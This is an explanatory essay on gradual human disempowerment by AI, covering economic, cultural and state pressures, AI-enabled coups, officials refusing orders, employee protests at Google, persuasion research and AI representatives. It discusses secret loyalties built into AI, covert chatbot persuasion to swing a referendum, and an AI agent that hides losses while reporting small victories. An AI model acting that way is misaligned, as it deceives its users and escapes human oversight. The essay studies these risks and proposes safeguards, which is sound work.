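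Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most have stopped working, yet many democracies protect their pensions, partly because so many of them vote. But workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger many workers too. Nobody has yet seen what happens in a country where almost no one's work is needed.

Another objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who then found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may be able to do the new jobs as well. In a simple model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a few years of rising pay would not show that the danger had passed.

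People could become richer through shares or government payments and still lose influence if AI systems made most of the decisions about what the economy produced. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some necessities became unaffordable. Owning shares might not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

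### How the pressures reinforce one another

None of this requires anyone to plan it. A company may replace its staff because AI is cheaper or because its rivals have already done so. It has to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but has few similar obligations for AI. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire. The company can spend some of its savings on lobbying against limits on AI, and a government that wants such limits has to worry about falling behind other countries.

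In the cultural part of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas and customs as spreading between people, some helping those who adopt them and others spreading at their expense. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat a belief, it may spread no matter how badly its human followers are doing.

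Their early example is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. The example shows that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily, but it is little evidence of whether a dangerous belief would persist too.

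Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy, or voters to correct the state, can shift the burden instead of removing it.

| Remedy | What it protects | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government payments to replace lost wages | People's incomes | People depend on a government that no longer depends on them |
| Government control of harmful AI content | Culture | Officials decide what people may see and hear |
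| More direct democracy | Control of the state | Policy follows public opinion, which AI may have shaped |

This is a reason to combine several remedies rather than give up on them. People with a secure income may depend on the government, but they have more time to organise against it than people who can't pay their rent.

### Why noticing might not be enough

Any limit on AI means giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the more people gain by evading the limit. Imagine two countries with equally large economies. One uses AI freely and grows by 5% a year, while the other limits it and grows by 2%. After 20 years, the first economy is nearly 80% larger. People in the slower country may understand the danger and still decide that they can't keep the limits, especially if the faster country is a military rival.

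An international agreement could solve this problem. There is a precedent in the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but industry was already developing substitutes, and the chemicals mattered far less to the economy than AI might. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

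The ability to object may also decline before people need it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep diverting money and experts from prevention to the latest visible crisis. They reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years if people have a right to contest decisions and some attention is reserved for important problems. These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The mechanism is easier to believe than the dates, because officials who always accept a recommendation get no practice at deciding, like benefits staff who forget how to handle a claim by hand. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for people, even though this is slower.

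### Orders that people refused to carry out

An order has no effect until somebody carries it out. On 20 October 1973, President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the public had learned that two senior officials thought the order was wrong. After an outcry, the administration appointed a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. In Moscow in 1991, a coup collapsed after an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

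Automation could remove the people who would refuse an illegal order. In the table below, such an order has to pass through a chain of ten officials, some of whom are replaced by machines that always obey. Each remaining official has a 20% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the order.

| Officials left in the chain | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 33% |
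| 2 | 64% |
| None | 100% |

Real officials offer less protection than this, because they influence one another and a leader can replace those who refuse. But finding replacements takes time and attracts attention. A leader who gives orders directly to machines avoids both the delay and the attention.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers future AI that surpasses top experts in the skills needed to seize power, and robots that can replace soldiers. It warns that a leader might openly make the AI workforce loyal to himself, a company executive might build in a secret loyalty, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems for itself. In one scenario, the armed forces rush to buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has made clear which takes priority.

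Human soldiers don't reliably prevent coups either. Forethought notes that there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep other forces from intervening. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons, as when a Kentucky county clerk stopped issuing marriage licences in 2015 after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. A society needs some chance that soldiers and officials will refuse orders, but not so much that elected governments can't govern.

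Research on protest movements suggests that much depends on cooperation. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Campaigns did better when members of the security forces changed sides, although soldiers may also desert a government because it is already losing.

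Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and suggested that movements were relying too heavily on street demonstrations and neglecting methods such as general strikes. If AI replaced both workers and soldiers, a movement could still hold demonstrations, but strikes and defections would achieve much less.

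### Whether the machines could refuse instead

Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends. Such systems might refuse more consistently than people, who fear for their jobs and families. This need not conflict with corrigibility, because a system can refuse to attack a crowd and still let people switch it off.

Many copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision, so one false story about an emergency might convince them all, whereas a leader has to persuade or replace each human official who objects. Forethought points out that AI systems often have less context than people and that their controllers can feed them misleading information. The law may also be unclear in a constitutional crisis, when courts and the president disagree about who is in charge.

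The bigger difficulty is that someone can retrain the system. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to ensure that nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. It also suggests building hard-coded off switches into autonomous weapons and using human soldiers to respond to any domestic uprising.

Contracts are another proposed safeguard, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. But the US government's dispute with Anthropic over such terms showed that the government didn't need to change them if it could find a supplier that doesn't impose them. Such limits will hold only if most of the capable suppliers insist on them or a legislature makes them law.

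### Google's employees and two government contracts

Employees can sometimes force a company to give up a project. In 2017, Google began working on Project Maven, in which the US military used AI to analyse drone footage. The following spring, about 4,000 employees, nearly one in 20, signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract and pledged not to develop AI for weapons.

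Employee protests did not end Google's work on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Israeli officials said the terms barred the companies from shutting down their services in response to a boycott, or from denying them to particular parts of the government. After sit-ins at two Google offices in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees. The company has said the work does not involve highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence.

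The two cases differ in more than the ban on withdrawal. Google let the Maven contract run out, so it never had to break an agreement, and Nimbus was worth much more at the start. By 2024, technology companies had also laid off many workers, which made protest riskier. Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. But if a contract bars withdrawal, employees have to object before the company signs it, when most of them may not know about the negotiations.

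Even the Maven protest had a limited effect. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. A similar protest would also be harder now that AI writes most of Google's new code. Google may still need its best researchers, so they could keep a great deal of leverage while the thousands who might sign a letter lose theirs.

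### Whether AI could weaken the will to object

If AI could change what people believe, a government might not have to replace its staff, because an official who agrees with an order has no reason to refuse it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders ranged from laypeople to skilled people with strong incentives to succeed, and the AI systems out-persuaded the experts. The conversations were all in text, so someone who relies on a friendly face or a long acquaintance might do better in person.

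A company could also try covert persuasion, for example by having its chatbot quietly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. People can recognise an open attempt to persuade them and look for opposing arguments, but they might never notice a covert one.

If the chatbot led one voter in 100 to switch from the winning side to the losing side, a referendum that would have gone 50.6% to 49.4% would go 49.6% to 50.4%. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could decide a close vote this way, unless rival chatbots were pushing the other way. Someone who tried this would risk exposure, since many people would have the evidence in their chat histories.

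The experiments don't show whether AI could make a soldier obey an order he thinks is wrong. Changing someone's mind about an economic policy is probably easier than overcoming a moral objection or loyalty to friends in the crowd. On the other hand, an average of fewer than three conversations per person is too few to test the cultural change Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people get most of their news, advice and company from AI for years. A government might not need to persuade anyone if AI surveillance let it find the organisers of a protest before it began.

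People who object to an institution can use persuasive AI too. A tenants' group that could never afford a professional campaigner can now get skilled campaigning help from AI for very little money. Whether this helps them overall depends on whether they can use models as good as their opponents' and on who controls what those models will say.

### AI representatives

Each person could have a personal AI agent that defends their interests by reading new laws, negotiating with companies and objecting to bad decisions. This would help because most people have no time to follow what institutions do, while large companies have lawyers and lobbyists to do it. Kulveit and colleagues accept the idea as one way to strengthen human influence, and add that such agents might keep up with competition that is too fast for people.

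A representative can use only the bargaining power its client has. A good lawyer helps a tenant because a court can enforce the lease. If the landlord could ignore the court, a better lawyer would make little difference. Similarly, a government that no longer needs a person's taxes, work or vote can disregard an objection from that person's AI agent, however well written. Representatives would help most if people had them while institutions still had to listen, and used them to secure rights that would be hard to take away later.

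AI representatives would also have to be trustworthy. A representative that pursued a proxy goal, such as its client's satisfaction rating, might report small victories and hide large losses. If most people used the same company's model, a single fault or secret loyalty could mislead them all at once. A person could guard against this by asking a second company's model to check the first model's work on a few important matters.

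### A few people in charge, or nobody

Some critics think a small group of people is more likely than AI systems to end up holding all the power. Forethought argues that an AI-enabled coup is possible even if developers succeed in making AI do what they intend, because the AI may then serve one person instead of the public. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny this danger, but say people should also consider that a great deal of power might effectively pass to AI systems.

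One way to tell the two apart is whether anyone could change course. A dictator with an obedient robot army could decide to hold elections. In the gradual story, even a president or chief executive might be unable to turn back, because any country or company that gave up AI would lose to those that kept it.

Guarding against a coup can conflict with limiting the competition that pushes people out. Spreading AI among many companies and governments makes a coup harder, but it may also increase that competition. Putting one organisation in charge could slow the competition, but it could also create an ideal target for anyone who wants to seize power. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off and advises against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. An agreement that bound several independent developers to the same limits would avoid the worst of both problems,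 if governments could enforce it.

Other measures help in either case. Requiring several people to approve the use of force, for example, makes it harder for one leader to act alone and keeps people in a job that AI might otherwise take over.

### Slow institutions and societal resilience

Other researchers expect institutions to change too slowly for people to become unnecessary soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent actors. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

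They also see AI's performance on open-ended work falling further behind its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has improved rapidly. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, and better models could change the result.

Slow change would give people more time, but it doesn't refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, which is about small steps over a long period. It does affect how much leverage people have along the way. If a drug can't be sold until a human official approves it, that official can refuse. An approval step that frustrates a company by causing delay may therefore be one of the places where people still have a say.

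Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every such delay. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and want to find out whether drug testing, for example, could be faster. Some delays protect patients and others only waste time, so it makes sense to ask what each one prevents before removing it. An agency could speed up a trial by having software prepare the paperwork, while leaving approval of the drug to people who are free to refuse.

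Their main proposal is societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society can limit the damage and recover when an AI system fails or someone misuses it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and restricting access will be enough. A hospital that can keep running during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used a well-behaved model, a stolen one or no AI at all.

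Resilience is easiest to judge after a sudden shock, such as a power cut, because everyone can see whether the service returns. When people lose influence slowly, there may be no such moment, and the institutions responsible for recovery may themselves have changed. But some preparations help with both. For example, a benefits office that keeps enough trained staff to survive an outage also keeps people who can refuse an unlawful instruction to cut off payments.

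### How to measure leverage

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People who hand over a lot of work to AI may still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An assessor therefore needs to know whether people have kept these, as well as how much work AI does.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several measures, each of which has weaknesses.

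| Measure | What a change might show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of GDP going to workers and to AI | How much the economy still needs people's work | Pay may rise for years before it collapses |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Who directs investment and hiring | A manager may sign decisions without really making them |
| Complexity of new laws | Whether people can understand the rules they live under | Laws can become longer for reasons unrelated to AI |
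| AI's role in the police and armed forces | How many people could refuse an order | Governments may keep the details secret |

An assessor can get more direct evidence by tracing one serious order, such as one to stop all benefit payments in a city that has voted against the government. She should list everyone who would have to act before the payments stopped, and find out whether each of them could refuse, how quickly the government could replace them, and whether anyone outside would hear about it. If one administrator could stop the payments overnight with a single password, the benefits office offers almost no protection against such an order, even if it still employs hundreds of people.
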